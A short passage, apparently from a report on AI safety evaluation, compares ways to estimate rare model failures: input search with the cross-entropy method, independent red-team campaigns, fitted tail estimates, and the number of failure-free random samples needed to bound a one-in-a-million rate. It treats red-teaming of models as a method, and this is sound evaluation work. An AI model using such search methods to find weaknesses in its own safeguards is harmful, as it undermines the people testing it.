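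For software that fills in a fixed form, such as a dosage calculator, the developer can list the possible inputs and search them with the cross-entropy method. To find out whether skilled attackers can obtain one specific piece of information, several independent red-team campaigns are more useful than a larger benchmark.

A fitted tail is useful when a developer can test only 1,000 prompts, drawn from the right source, and wants to know how bad the worst of 100,000 will be. But if a release depends on showing that the average failure rate is below one in a million, without assuming anything about the tail or the search, the developer needs about three million responses without a failure, all to randomly drawn prompts.
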